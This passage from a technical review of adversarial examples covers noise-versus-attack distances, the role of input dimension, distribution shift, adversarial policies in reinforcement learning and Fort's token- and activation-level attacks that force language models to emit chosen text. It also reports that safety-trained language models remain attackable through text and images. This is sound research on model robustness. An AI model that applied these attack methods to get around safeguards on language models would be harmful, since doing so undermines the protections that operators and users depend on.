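Suppose the decision boundary near a picture is flat and lies at distance d. Add random noise with a standard deviation of σ to each of the n pixel values. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the picture across it. Because the noise is equally strong in every direction, that part follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, however large n is. If 1% of the noisy copies cross the boundary, d must therefore be 2.33σ. The noise as a whole is much longer, because it is made up of n such parts:

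distance to the boundary = 2.33 × σ

typical length of the noise = √n × σ

In three dimensions, the typical noise is shorter than the distance to the boundary, but in 3,072 dimensions it is about 24 times as long. A 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 dimensions, so the noise is about 388σ long, or 167 times the distance to the boundary. A network that classifies an image correctly under 99% of such noise can still fail after a perturbation 167 times shorter, even if its decision boundary has no strange features.

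Real boundaries aren't flat, so Ford and colleagues compared the formula with measurements. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used PGD to find the nearest error they could. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained normally or with noise, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. For most images, the distance to the error was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its errors were farther away than they would be with a flat boundary.

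In one example, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. If the boundary with that label were flat, this error rate would put it at a distance of 0.246 from the photograph. An attack aimed at that label succeeded at 0.189, but an attack that could choose any wrong label succeeded at only 0.024, so the error rate for one wrong label can't be used to find the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

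A theorem supports part of the argument without assuming a flat boundary. If 1% of the noisy copies of a picture are errors, then at least half of all the copies lie within 2.33σ of an error, whatever the shape of the error region. A flat boundary puts the copies as far from errors as possible, and the networks in the study came close to this limit. The theorem does not guarantee that the clean picture itself is near an error, so that part of the argument depends on the measurements.

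The connection between adversarial robustness and accuracy in noise also held for several published defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing. These had seemed to stop attacks but had only made the gradient harder to use, and none of them improved accuracy in noise. The connection did not hold on MNIST, where an adversarially trained network resisted small perturbations but had an accuracy of 78.2% in strong noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network learning to threshold its inputs, which makes its response far from linear.

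Errors in noise imply that the boundary is nearby, but the nearby boundary also causes those errors. The calculation therefore reduces two puzzles to one, but it doesn't explain why training puts the boundary there.

### Stable in noise, fragile under attack

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) show in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* that pictures vulnerable to a small adversarial change often withstand much larger random ones. They trained networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart and found the smallest successful change along each picture's gradient. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as that change. In a typical task, the attack worked on about 90% of the test pictures that the network had labelled correctly. At least one of the 2,000 random perturbations flipped the label of 0.17% of those vulnerable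 pictures at twice the length, 2.57% at five times and 40.57% at ten times. For a standard ImageNet network, the figure at ten times the length was 2.5%.

They also prove that if a flat boundary lies at distance ε and the noise comes evenly from a ball of radius δ, then:

chance that one random perturbation crosses the boundary ≤ ½ × (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

The chance shrinks exponentially as n grows, so testing a network with random noise is a very inefficient way to look for adversarial examples.

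This result is consistent with Ford and colleagues' claim that errors in noise reveal adversarial examples, because the two results concern different amounts of noise. The table applies the flat-boundary calculation to noise of several lengths.

| Length of the noise compared with the distance to the boundary | Chance of an error, 3,072 values | Chance of an error, 150,528 values |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times | about 10⁻²⁸ | practically 0 |
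| 10 times | about 1 in 70 million | practically 0 |
| 24 times | 1% | about 10⁻⁵⁸ |
| 167 times | 37% | 1% |

Sutton and colleagues stopped at noise 10 times the length, which should have almost no effect, whereas Ford and colleagues raised the noise until 1% of copies failed.

The measured rates are much higher than a flat boundary at the attack's distance would produce. With a chance of 1 in 70 million per attempt, 2,000 attempts should flip about 0.003% of pictures, but they flipped 40.57%. The most likely reason is that the attack was weak. It moved in a single fixed direction, so it may have missed closer errors. If the true distance was about 60% of the one the attack found, the same noise would cause roughly one error in 2,000 attempts. A curved boundary could also explain the difference.

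### Training on noise

Three of these studies trained networks on noisy pictures, with very different results. Kindermans and Staats added noise with a standard deviation of 0.08 to their pictures of curves. Accuracy under a pixel attack of length 0.15 rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and the remaining errors were mostly on hard pictures. Ford and colleagues found a moderate improvement on photographs, but less than adversarial training gave. Sutton and colleagues found no significant reduction in the share of CIFAR-10 pictures that an attack could flip, and accuracy fell sharply.

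Much of the difference follows from the flat-boundary formula. To keep the boundary more than 0.15 away, a network trained with noise of 0.08 needs an error rate below about 3% on a picture's noisy copies. To keep it more than 0.5 away, the usual CIFAR-10 limit, a network trained with noise of 0.1 needs an error rate below 1 in 3.5 million. Stronger noise relaxes that requirement, to 2.3% at 0.25, but makes the pictures much harder to recognize. After training on noise of 0.25, Ford and colleagues' network reached only 62.2% accuracy on new pictures with the same noise.

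Networks trained on noise fall well short of these requirements on photographs. With noise of 0.1 in both training and testing, the network still misclassified at least 1 in 1,000 noisy copies of about 40% of CIFAR-10 test pictures. If the boundary is flat, that error rate puts it within 0.31 of those pictures. This is partly due to a shortage of data. At a noise level of 0.15, the network labelled 99.9% of its noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures. Adversarially trained networks similarly resist attacks better on the pictures they were trained on. Kindermans and Staats had 66 million pictures and a task with exact labels, so their network could learn to handle noise almost perfectly.

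Sutton and colleagues' negative result is also less general than it looks. They counted a picture as vulnerable if their attack could flip it with any change up to an l2 length of 5, ten times the usual limit, so noise training could double the distance to the boundary for many pictures without lowering that count. They also used very strong noise, with maximum lengths of up to 32 in pictures whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. At that strength, the typical change to a pixel is more than half its range, so a loss of accuracy is to be expected.

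Even so, they are right that noise is an inefficient substitute for adversarial training, since so little of a random perturbation points towards the boundary. Kindermans and Staats also found that when they doubled the width and height of the pictures, their defence weakened against the same typical change per pixel, with accuracy falling from 92.84% to 88.52%. The larger pictures have four times as many pixels, so that change has twice the length. Robustness to a change of the same length improved, but they don't expect the method to scale indefinitely.

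Training for a shift can remove most of the vulnerability on an artificial task with nearly unlimited data. On photographs, the closest equivalent is adversarial training, which has reached about 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is roughly what we would expect if the shift were a large part of the cause but networks also had trouble generalizing on the shifted inputs. But it doesn't prove that the shift is a cause, because training on perturbed pictures would also help if the cause were an excessively steep response or a reliance on faint patterns.

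### Robustness to one shift and not another

If networks failed because they couldn't handle distribution shifts in general, we might expect training on one shift to help with others. Ford and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of altered CIFAR-10 images, averaging each result over five levels of severity.

| Change to the pictures | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained | Trained on noise of 0.1 |
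|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise (random speckling, as in dim light) | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Pixelation | 74.0% | 85.3% | 89.0% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Reduced contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Average over the benchmark | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Both kinds of training raised average accuracy but substantially lowered it in fog and at low contrast. With the most severe loss of contrast, adversarial training lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. (Gilmer and Hendrycks's comment for *Distill* gives these two figures for fog, but the full results give 76.6% and 44.2% for the most severe fog.) A likely reason is that both methods teach a network to ignore faint, fine-grained detail, and the useful detail in a foggy picture is also faint.

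Robustness to one shift may not carry over to another that looks almost the same. An ImageNet network trained on noise labelled 57% of very noisy photographs correctly. Its accuracy was only 10% after the same noisy photographs were compressed as JPEGs, although people can hardly see the difference.

The same problem appears with natural shifts. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, such as added noise or adversarial perturbations, and others were natural, such as a newly collected set of photographs. Robustness to the synthetic shifts often brought little or no robustness to the natural ones. Results were generally poor, and the main exception was training on larger and more varied data sets, which helped in several cases.

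A network trained to handle one distribution shift may do worse on another, so any explanation of adversarial examples based on distribution shift has to specify which shift.

### Can a shift be a testable cause?

If any distribution an attacker can reach counts as a shift, then every successful attack involves one, and no experiment could count against the distribution-shift explanation. To make the explanation testable, researchers have to define the training distribution before they look at the network's errors.

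Even when a distribution is known, people can disagree about what lies inside it. Kindermans and Staats regard their noise training as inflating the manifold until it includes the attacked pictures. The noise has a typical length of 4.8, and the attack has a length of 0.15. The attacked pictures are well inside the noisy distribution if we go by probability density, which is highest near the clean pictures. But random noise in 3,600 dimensions almost never has a length near 0.15, so the network practically never saw a picture that close to a clean one during training.

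Whether adversarial examples survive without a shift can depend on how "in-distribution" is defined. If an input is in-distribution whenever the process that generates the data could produce it, the camera experiment and the concentric spheres both show that errors can occur near correctly classified inputs without a shift. If the errors must instead fill a region that random draws reach fairly often, an accurate network has few such errors by definition, because they would appear in its test error. The claim that adversarial examples lie outside the distribution would then be true of every accurate network, so it would not explain why they exist.

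A comparison within one network avoids this problem. Researchers can use the same distance measure to find how far an attacker has to move a picture along the manifold or off it to cause an error. Shamir and colleagues did this with an approximate manifold and found that attacks leaving it needed much smaller changes. The pictures of curves have an exact manifold, but Kindermans and Staats measured on-manifold attacks in the numbers that generate a curve and other attacks in pixels, so their accuracy figures don't compare changes of equal size.

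## What happens when only the number of dimensions changes?

To isolate the effect of dimension, researchers would ideally train networks on the same pictures and vary only the number of input values. Comparing MNIST with ImageNet doesn't do this, because photographs differ from handwritten digits in much more than size. The closest practical test is to resize the pictures in a single data set, but this changes other things too.

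Changing only the number of dimensions, n, changes what a given distance means. If someone doubles a picture's width and height by copying each pixel into a 2 by 2 block, the picture looks the same, but its l2 norm doubles, and so does its l2 distance from every other picture enlarged the same way. This is why Simon-Gabriel and colleagues let the l2 limit grow with √n. Other studies report the mean squared error (MSE), which is the squared l2 length of the perturbation divided by n.

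Resizing can also change the content, because shrinking a picture removes detail that a network may have relied on. Enlarging it adds pixels but no detail. The network may also suit one size better than another, since a filter that spans a whole pen stroke in a small picture spans only part of it in a large one. *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) notes that a trained network's weights work best on features of a particular scale, and reports that larger ImageNet pictures may be easier to attack.

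### Enlarged digits

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by copying each pixel into a b by b block of identical pixels. They proved that this makes the digits no harder to classify robustly, once distances are scaled to match.

Suppose a classifier of ordinary digits withstands every perturbation up to an l2 length of ε. To classify the enlarged digits, we can average each block and give the result to that classifier. Averaging divides the length of any perturbation by at least b, so the combined classifier withstands every perturbation up to bε. No classifier of the enlarged digits can exceed b times the original limit, because an attacker can enlarge a successful perturbation in the same way as the picture, which makes it exactly b times as long.

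Ordinary training didn't find such a classifier. At the same l2 perturbation size, the networks trained on enlarged digits were far easier to fool than the network trained on the originals, although they could in principle have withstood perturbations b times as large. Shafahi and colleagues blame the training process, since the fundamental limit hadn't meaningfully changed. The network's design may also have contributed, because they adapted only its fully connected layer to the larger images and left the filters unchanged.

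Adversarial training removed the effect of image size. The l2 change needed to fool the network doubled when the digits grew from 28 to 56 pixels across, and doubled again at 112, so robustness per pixel was about the same at all three sizes. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that strong enough adversarial training removed the effect of size on enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared two ten-class data sets with nearly the same input dimension. Digits at 56 by 56 pixels have 3,136 values, and CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072. With either kind of training, the CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to fool. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the complexity of the pictures accounts for most of the difference between data sets. The comparison shows that dimension isn't the only factor, but it can't rule out that dimension matters for pictures of the same kind.

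### Pixels that never change

Another way to add dimensions is to put a border around each picture. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) reports that padding MNIST digits with grey pixels made networks more vulnerable, although the border carries no information about the digit.

The weight of a pixel that is always grey changes during training because the pixel's value is above 0, unlike the leftover weights described earlier. On ordinary pictures this weight adds a constant to a neuron's sum, but an attacker can change the constant by changing the pixel. Haldar and colleagues argue that this weakness matters more than leftover weights, because if training continues long enough, the trained weights keep growing and the leftover ones become negligible in comparison.

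They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the l-infinity change needed to fool a two-layer network approaches 0 as the gap between the input dimension and the data's own dimension grows, while the network's accuracy on ordinary inputs is unaffected. But the theorem doesn't isolate the effect of dimension as well as the grey border does. In its model of the data, the inputs in each cluster share a label and a random offset specific to that cluster, spread thinly over all the coordinates. The added coordinates therefore contain a faint clue to the class, which makes the result partly an example of non-robust features.

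### The same photographs at four sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues started with large pictures and shrank them, so that the bigger versions contained real detail instead of copied pixels. They used three data sets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated pictures, and the network must say which of ten image generators made each one.

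They made versions of each picture that were 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels across, or 12,288 to 480,000 input values. For each size they trained four designs: MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and a small classifier that uses the output of CLIP's image encoder. Each design had an ordinary version, an adversarially trained version, and two versions that cleaned the picture before classifying it, one with JPEG compression and the other with a denoising network. This made 192 networks in total, each trained on a single size.

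They attacked each correctly classified picture with many small gradient steps, looking for the smallest change that altered its label. They then found the MSE needed to fool a network on 90% of these pictures. The table gives this MSE and the corresponding l2 length for the most robust network at each size.

| Data set | Measure | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
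| VegSeed | MSE, in millionths | 667 | 100 | 74 | 43 |
| VegSeed | l2 length | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | MSE, in millionths | 316 | 149 | 87 | 57 |
| Food-30 | l2 length | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | MSE, in millionths | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| ResynthDB | l2 length | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Measured by MSE, larger images were consistently easier to attack. On VegSeed, the typical change per value fell from about 6.6/255 to 1.7/255. But the total l2 length of the change rose on VegSeed and Food-30 and hardly changed on ResynthDB. MSE is probably the better measure here, since an explanation of adversarial examples has to account for changes that people don't notice, and visibility depends more on the change per pixel than on the total. Still, the claim that higher dimension makes attacks easier depends on using MSE rather than total l2 length.

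The largest pictures have 39 times as many values as the smallest. If the networks averaged neighbouring pixels, as a robust classifier of enlarged digits can, the MSE needed for a successful attack would stay the same. If the l2 distance to the decision boundary stayed the same, as it roughly does in networks with random starting weights, the MSE would fall by a factor of 39. It fell by factors of about 15, 6 and 23, so these networks are between the two cases. Some undefended networks did worse. On ResynthDB, the MSE for the ordinary ResNet-50 fell by a factor of about 130, so even the l2 length of a successful attack shrank.

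A network for larger pictures doesn't have to be more fragile. A network for 256-pixel photographs could average each 4 by 4 block and pass the result to the best 64-pixel network. If the small photographs are close to these averages, fooling the combined network on Food-30 would take an MSE of about 316 millionths, rather than 87. The combined network would be less accurate, though, since the networks for small pictures typically classified unaltered pictures less well. So either the networks for large pictures gained accuracy from fine detail that an attacker can alter with a small MSE, or training left them sensitive to fine detail that they didn't need.

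ResynthDB gives some support to the first possibility. Image generators may leave faint traces in the finest detail, and shrinking a picture would remove many of them. The drop was largest on this data set, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that dimension matters more when a task depends on weak cues. If the larger pictures did contain clues that the smaller ones lacked, the content wasn't completely fixed.

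### More pixels for the attacker, or a different network?

The CLIP-based classifiers help separate the effect of the number of pixels an attacker can change from the effect of the network's design. CLIP's encoder resizes every picture to 224 by 224, and its weights stayed the same throughout the study. Only the small classifier on top was trained separately for each image size. Even so, the MSE needed to fool the undefended version on Food-30 fell from 4.0 millionths at 64 pixels to 0.6 millionths at 400.

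*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) made a cleaner comparison, because the network and the original pictures stayed the same. It tested networks that score how well a picture fits the classes they were trained on. These networks take pictures 224 or 384 pixels across, so the researchers first enlarged the 32-pixel CIFAR pictures. An attacker could change either the small picture before enlargement or the large one afterwards. The small pictures were harder to attack.

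We would expect that direction, because an attacker who controls all the pixels of the large picture can copy the effect of any change to the small one, usually without a larger change per pixel. The attacker can also choose from many finer patterns. The experiment therefore confirms that the attacker's extra freedom matters, but it doesn't show whether a network designed for small pictures would be more robust.

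Larger pictures can also improve robustness. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) adversarially trained networks only on pictures 224 pixels across, then tested them on pictures of several sizes. All the networks were most robust to l-infinity attacks at 256 or 288 pixels. For l2 attacks, when the limit on the perturbation grew in proportion to the picture's width, the larger size improved robustness only marginally. These tests cover a narrow range, since a 288-pixel picture has only 65% more values than a 224-pixel one. But like the results for enlarged digits, they suggest that robustness per pixel need not fall as pictures get larger.

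Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that their adversarially trained networks did become more fragile per pixel, perhaps because of the training method. They stopped the training attack at the first wrong label, so the networks learned from changes barely large enough to fool them. Such training does less to make a network resist larger changes. In the enlarged-digit experiment, by contrast, the training attack changed each picture as much as a fixed limit allowed.

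### Classes that shrink as pictures grow

The geometric theorems predict easier attacks in higher dimensions if each class is spread widely enough over the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues checked whether real classes are. They fitted a box around all the pictures of a class, turned to line up with the directions in which those pictures vary most and least. They then wrote the volume of the box as

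volume = exp(−λn)

where the cube of all possible pictures has a volume of 1. A larger λ means a more localised class. The typical side of the box, taken as a geometric average, is exp(−λ).

| Data set | Average λ at 32 pixels | Average λ at 96 pixels | Typical side at 32 pixels | Typical side at 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 | 2.91 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Food-30 | 0.82 | 2.27 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
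| ResynthDB | 1.28 | 2.70 | 0.28 | 0.07 |

λ rose with each increase in size, so the classes became more localised. One likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are more alike in a high-resolution picture. Even if λ had stayed the same, the volume would have shrunk exponentially with n.

This removes the guarantee in Shafahi and colleagues' theorem. For a class confined to such a box, the theorem guarantees adversarial examples only when the MSE of the attack exceeds roughly λ/π. For VegSeed at 32 pixels, that threshold is 0.25, which means changing a typical pixel by half its range. At 96 pixels, it is 0.93. The attacks in the study succeeded with an MSE below 0.001. As resolution rises, the theorem therefore covers only larger changes, while actual attacks get easier.

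The study is therefore evidence that higher dimension contributes to adversarial examples, but not for the reason given in the usual proof. Attacks on these networks got easier even though the classes became narrower, so the spread of the classes can't be the reason. The result also doesn't show that a robust classifier exists, because Pal and colleagues' sufficient condition also requires the classes to be well separated, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider generally impossible to check for real photographs.

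The values of λ are rough. To measure a box in n directions, the researchers needed more than n pictures, so they made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and compressing the originals. VegSeed has only 300 originals per class, and a 96-pixel picture has 27,648 values. When there are barely more pictures than directions, the thinnest sides of the box appear thinner than they are. If the pictures were independent, this error would account for only about 0.4 of the 2.1 rise in λ on VegSeed, but variants of one photograph aren't independent, so the error may be larger. The problem is smaller at 32 pixels, but even those values of λ are far too high for the theorem to apply.

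### Choosing the wrong label

A targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong label, while an untargeted one can settle for whichever is easiest to reach. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that the difference should matter less in high dimensions. If inputs are spread over the cube and every label covers at least a share V of it, then the extra l2 distance needed to reach a chosen label is about

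√(ln(1/V) / π)

The extra distance is 0.9 when V is 1/15 and only 2.1 when V is one in a million. It doesn't depend on n, whereas the l2 length of a fixed change per pixel grows with √n, so the extra distance becomes relatively unimportant as n increases.

In the experiments, reaching a chosen label on Food-30 required 3.6 times the MSE of an untargeted attack at 64 pixels and 2.6 times at 400. On VegSeed the ratio fell from 3.8 to about 2.3. On ResynthDB it fell and then rose to 3.9 at 400 pixels, where the perturbations were so small that the ratio is hard to measure. These ratios are averages over the target labels, and the hardest labels required between 3 and 6.5 times the untargeted MSE.

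The falling ratios fit the prediction but aren't strong evidence for the proof, which relies on the same assumption about spread-out data. On Food-30, the gap in l2 distance grew from about 1.7 to 3.2, while the formula gives about 1.0 at every size for 30 equal classes. The results show more clearly that attackers could reach any label from any other at every resolution, and that the MSE needed fell as the pictures grew.

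### How many dimensions does a class fill?

Salvatore and colleagues argue that what matters is the dimension of the set of pictures that a network confidently assigns to a class, rather than the dimension of the input or the data. They estimate that this set has about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, and more than 130,000 of 150,528 for an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, while natural pictures of a class stay at about 20. If these estimates are right, a larger input adds many dimensions to the set the network assigns to a class, but almost none to the set of natural pictures of that class.

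The high figures come from the participation ratio, which measures how evenly a set of pictures varies across directions. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are now the variances along the set's main directions, then:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 3,072 if it is equal in every direction of a CIFAR-10 picture. A second method, which compares each picture's distances to its two nearest neighbours, estimated at least 500 dimensions for the CIFAR-10 network and about 20 for natural pictures. The figure of 500 is a lower limit because the method would need far more samples to detect a higher dimension.

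The participation ratio depends heavily on how the researchers produced the pictures. Their search started from random noise, which varies equally in every direction, and a million pictures of pure noise would have a measured ratio of about 3,063. The figure of 3,060 therefore probably means that a slight change to noise is enough to make an ordinary network confidently classify it as a cat. That is a striking weakness, but the figure may not reveal the shape of the whole set. An informal online critique reports that starting from single-colour pictures gave estimates of only about 3 and 13 by the two methods.

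This also affects how we interpret the correlation with robustness across 18 networks. For the most robust ones, the participation ratio fell to about 250. Small changes to the input have less effect on a robust network's output, so the search has to alter the noise more to reach high confidence, which leaves less of the original noise in the final picture. Some of the correlation would appear even if dimension had no effect on robustness.

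Other results are harder to dismiss. In the most robust networks, for a few classes with participation ratios of 80 to 140, the search turned noise into recognisable images of dogs, horses and deer. Salvatore and colleagues also repeated the search from natural pictures. The distances to a class were slightly shorter than those from noise, but the two sets of distances were strongly correlated across networks. This checked the distances but not the estimate of dimension.

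A high dimension also doesn't prove that a class fills much of the input space. For example, the pictures whose pixel values each differ by at most 0.005 from those of one cat photograph form a set with all 3,072 dimensions, but its volume is only about 10⁻⁶¹⁴⁴ of the cube's. A class could also lie close to every picture without filling much of the space, if it consisted of thin tubes running throughout it. The explanation of adversarial examples depends only on this closeness, which the researchers can measure directly without estimating a dimension.

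The comparison with people also depends on which pictures are measured. In the critique, adding strong noise around recognisable objects gave an estimate of about 250 dimensions by both methods. This estimate is no more rigorous than the original, but it is about the same as the participation ratio of the most robust networks.

### Opponents who control what an agent sees

The number of dimensions may matter for systems that choose actions as well as for image classifiers. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) studied simulated robots trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Each robot observes its own body and the positions of its opponent's joints. An attacker who controls the opponent can't edit the victim's observations directly, but can change part of them by moving the opponent. The changes don't have to be small, so these attacks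 are adversarial examples only in Goodfellow's broader sense.

In one game, a runner has to get past a blocker. Gleave and colleagues trained a blocker against a fixed runner, using less than 3% as much training as the runner had. The blocker never stood up, yet it won 86% of the games, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. When the researchers replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position, the runner won 99% of the games. The blocker behaved the same way in both cases, so the attack had worked through the runner's observations.

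Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games, even though their behaviour was unfamiliar to their opponents. So a distribution shift did little harm here unless an attacker had optimised it, much as random noise does little harm to an image classifier.

Gleave and colleagues tested the effect of dimension with two versions of a sumo game, one with humanoid robots and one with four-legged "Ant" robots. The opponent controls 24 of the values that the victim observes in the humanoid version and 15 in the Ant version. As the researchers had predicted, the attack had a much lower win rate in the Ant version.

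This is weak evidence about dimension, because the two versions also differ in the robots' bodies. A player wins by staying on its feet until the other falls, and a four-legged robot is probably harder to topple. Results also varied widely among victims with the same number of observations. One humanoid victim fell over in 88% of games, while the attacks on two others won only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than normal opponents did.

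*Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares two ways of training a simulated robot, with the same number of observed values in each. The robot observes the position of a person who is irrelevant to its task. An attacker who controls the person can make the robot perform worse, but this effect was no longer apparent when the researchers randomised the training so that the robot experienced a much wider range of situations. They suggest that the robot had learned to respond correctly because its training covered the observations so broadly. This fits the joint argument, in which extra dimensions are dangerous only where the training data leave them unconstrained. The researchers doubt that training could achieve such broad coverage in more complex settings.

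## Must the input be continuous?

The third premise of the joint argument refers to a continuous input, but a digital picture isn't strictly continuous. Each of its values is a whole number from 0 to 255, and the model labeled the panda a "gibbon" after each value changed by about one level. Still, pictures are close enough to continuous to give an attacker three advantages: the changes can be very small, a gradient shows which ones to make, and there are many to choose from. Text and board games lack some of these advantages, yet models that process them also fail.

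### Counting the attacker's choices

We can measure the number of choices in bits, where one bit is a single yes-or-no choice. A 32 by 32 colour picture has 3,072 values of 8 bits each, or 24,576 bits. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, so an attacker who writes 20 tokens controls about 312 bits.

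| What the attacker chooses | Bits |
|---|---|
| All 3,072 values of the picture, without limit | 24,576 |
| The same values, each within 8 levels of the original | about 12,560 |
| The same values, each within 1 level of the original | about 4,870 |
| 20 tokens | about 312 |

Even with the tightest limit, the picture offers about 16 times as many bits as the tokens. But much of this difference comes from length, since a text of about 1,600 tokens has as many bits as the picture. Choosing one of ten labels takes only 3.3 bits, so 20 tokens could be more than enough to control a classifier, depending on how many input bits it takes to control one output bit.

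### Activations and tokens

Fort (2025, first released in 2023) measured this ratio for language models in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*. These models first turn each token into a list of d numbers, called activations, which the later layers process. Fort compared an attacker who can change these numbers with one who can only replace tokens. Both attackers try to make the model continue a random text with a target sequence of random tokens.

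He scored each attempt by the share of the chosen tokens that the model produced. The longest sequence for which this share stayed at half or more, t_max, grew in proportion to a, the number of tokens whose activations the attacker controlled:

t_max = κ × a

In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, t_max was 124 for one token, 262 for two, 511 for four and 910 for eight. The constant κ is the number of output tokens that the attacker gains for each input token. To compare different kinds of input, Fort converted both sides to bits. Each activation takes 16 bits, so if V is the size of the vocabulary, the number of input bits per output bit is

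χ = 16d / (κ × log₂ V)

For the smallest model in Pythia, a family of open language models, 8,192 input bits controlled 24.2 output tokens, or about 378 bits, so χ, the ratio of input bits to output bits, was 21.7.

| Model | Activations per token (d) | κ | χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70 million parameters | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
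| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |
| Phi-1, 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |

Fort takes the fairly stable values of χ as support for the idea that models are vulnerable because their inputs have many more dimensions than their outputs. Within the Pythia family, χ stayed between 15 and 25 while d grew fivefold. However, Phi-1's κ is only a third as large as that of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, although the two have the same number of activations per token. Something besides dimension, perhaps the training data, must matter too.

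Fort tested token attacks only on the smallest Pythia model. Forcing one output token took about 12 input tokens, and forcing four took about 33. On average, controlling a token's activations was about 200 times as effective as replacing the token. But replacing tokens was more effective per bit, with a χ of 8.3, so the continuous attack was stronger because it controlled more bits. He also suspects that models don't use all 16 bits of each activation. If only about 6 of them matter, the two values of χ are the same.

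The study supports a link between the size of the input and the amount of control it gives an attacker. It is weaker evidence about adversarial examples in the usual sense, because Fort set no limit on the size of the changes. Some link also follows from counting alone, since an attacker who can force any of 1,000 outputs needs at least 1,000 different inputs, so χ can't be less than 1.

The results are also weak evidence against the simplest version of the shift explanation. Changed activations usually match no token, so they are unlike anything the model was trained on, yet they gave less control per bit than familiar tokens in a strange order. The evidence is weak because it is uncertain how many bits the model uses.

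### Concentration without continuity

The geometric argument doesn't need continuous inputs either. For discrete inputs, the natural measure of distance is the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions where two inputs differ. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* uses a bound by the mathematician Michel Talagrand for inputs made up of n independent values:

share of inputs within b changes of an error ≥ 1 − exp(−b²/n) / (error rate)

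The bound doesn't depend on how many settings each value can take, so it covers single bits, tokens and real numbers alike. Suppose the inputs are strings of 3,072 random bits, and a classifier is wrong on the 1% of strings with the most 1s. A typical string has 1,536 of them, and flipping about 65 bits from 0 to 1 is enough to cause an error. The table shows the bound on how many changes are needed to turn 99% of inputs into errors when the error rate is 1%.

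| Number of values | Changes needed | Share of the input |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 361 | 58 | 16% |
| 3,072 | 169 | 5.5% |
| 150,528 | 1,178 | 0.8% |

The argument therefore depends on the number of values, so it guarantees almost nothing for a text of 20 tokens. It also assumes the values are independent, while the words in a sentence depend heavily on one another. *Computational Concentration of Measure* says that its attacks don't rule out robust classifiers for particular kinds of input, such as images or voice.

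Under the same assumption, attackers can find these errors efficiently even if the inputs aren't continuous. *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* (2018) proved this for Hamming distance, but only for error rates well above 1/√n, or about 2% for an input with n = 3,072 values. The later paper removed that restriction.

### What gradients add

In practice, the search takes much less computation with gradients. Fort's attack on activations took 300 gradient steps. His attack on tokens tried every token in the vocabulary at each position in turn, so replacing 12 tokens took about 600,000 trials.

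The security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes the advantage in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*: "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." He demonstrated this on a published defence for CIFAR-10 classifiers. The defenders' own attack followed the gradient but raised accuracy from 92% to 100% on the pictures tested. Carlini reversed the direction by changing one character of the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

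Carlini said that text models might be easier to defend because text has fewer dimensions, but that their defences would be much harder to check. He can tell within two days whether a defence for images works, and he doubts that anyone can do the same for a language model. A failed attack is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for text than for images. Attacks through text still succeed against safety-trained language models, as Howe, Mckenzie and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. Models that also accept images can be attacked through those too, and automated attacks are generally easier through images than through text.

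Gradients aren't essential even for pictures, as Madan and colleagues' camera search showed.

### Two extra stones

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a grid and capture stones by surrounding them. Each point is black, white or empty, so the smallest change to a position involves a whole stone, which anyone can see.

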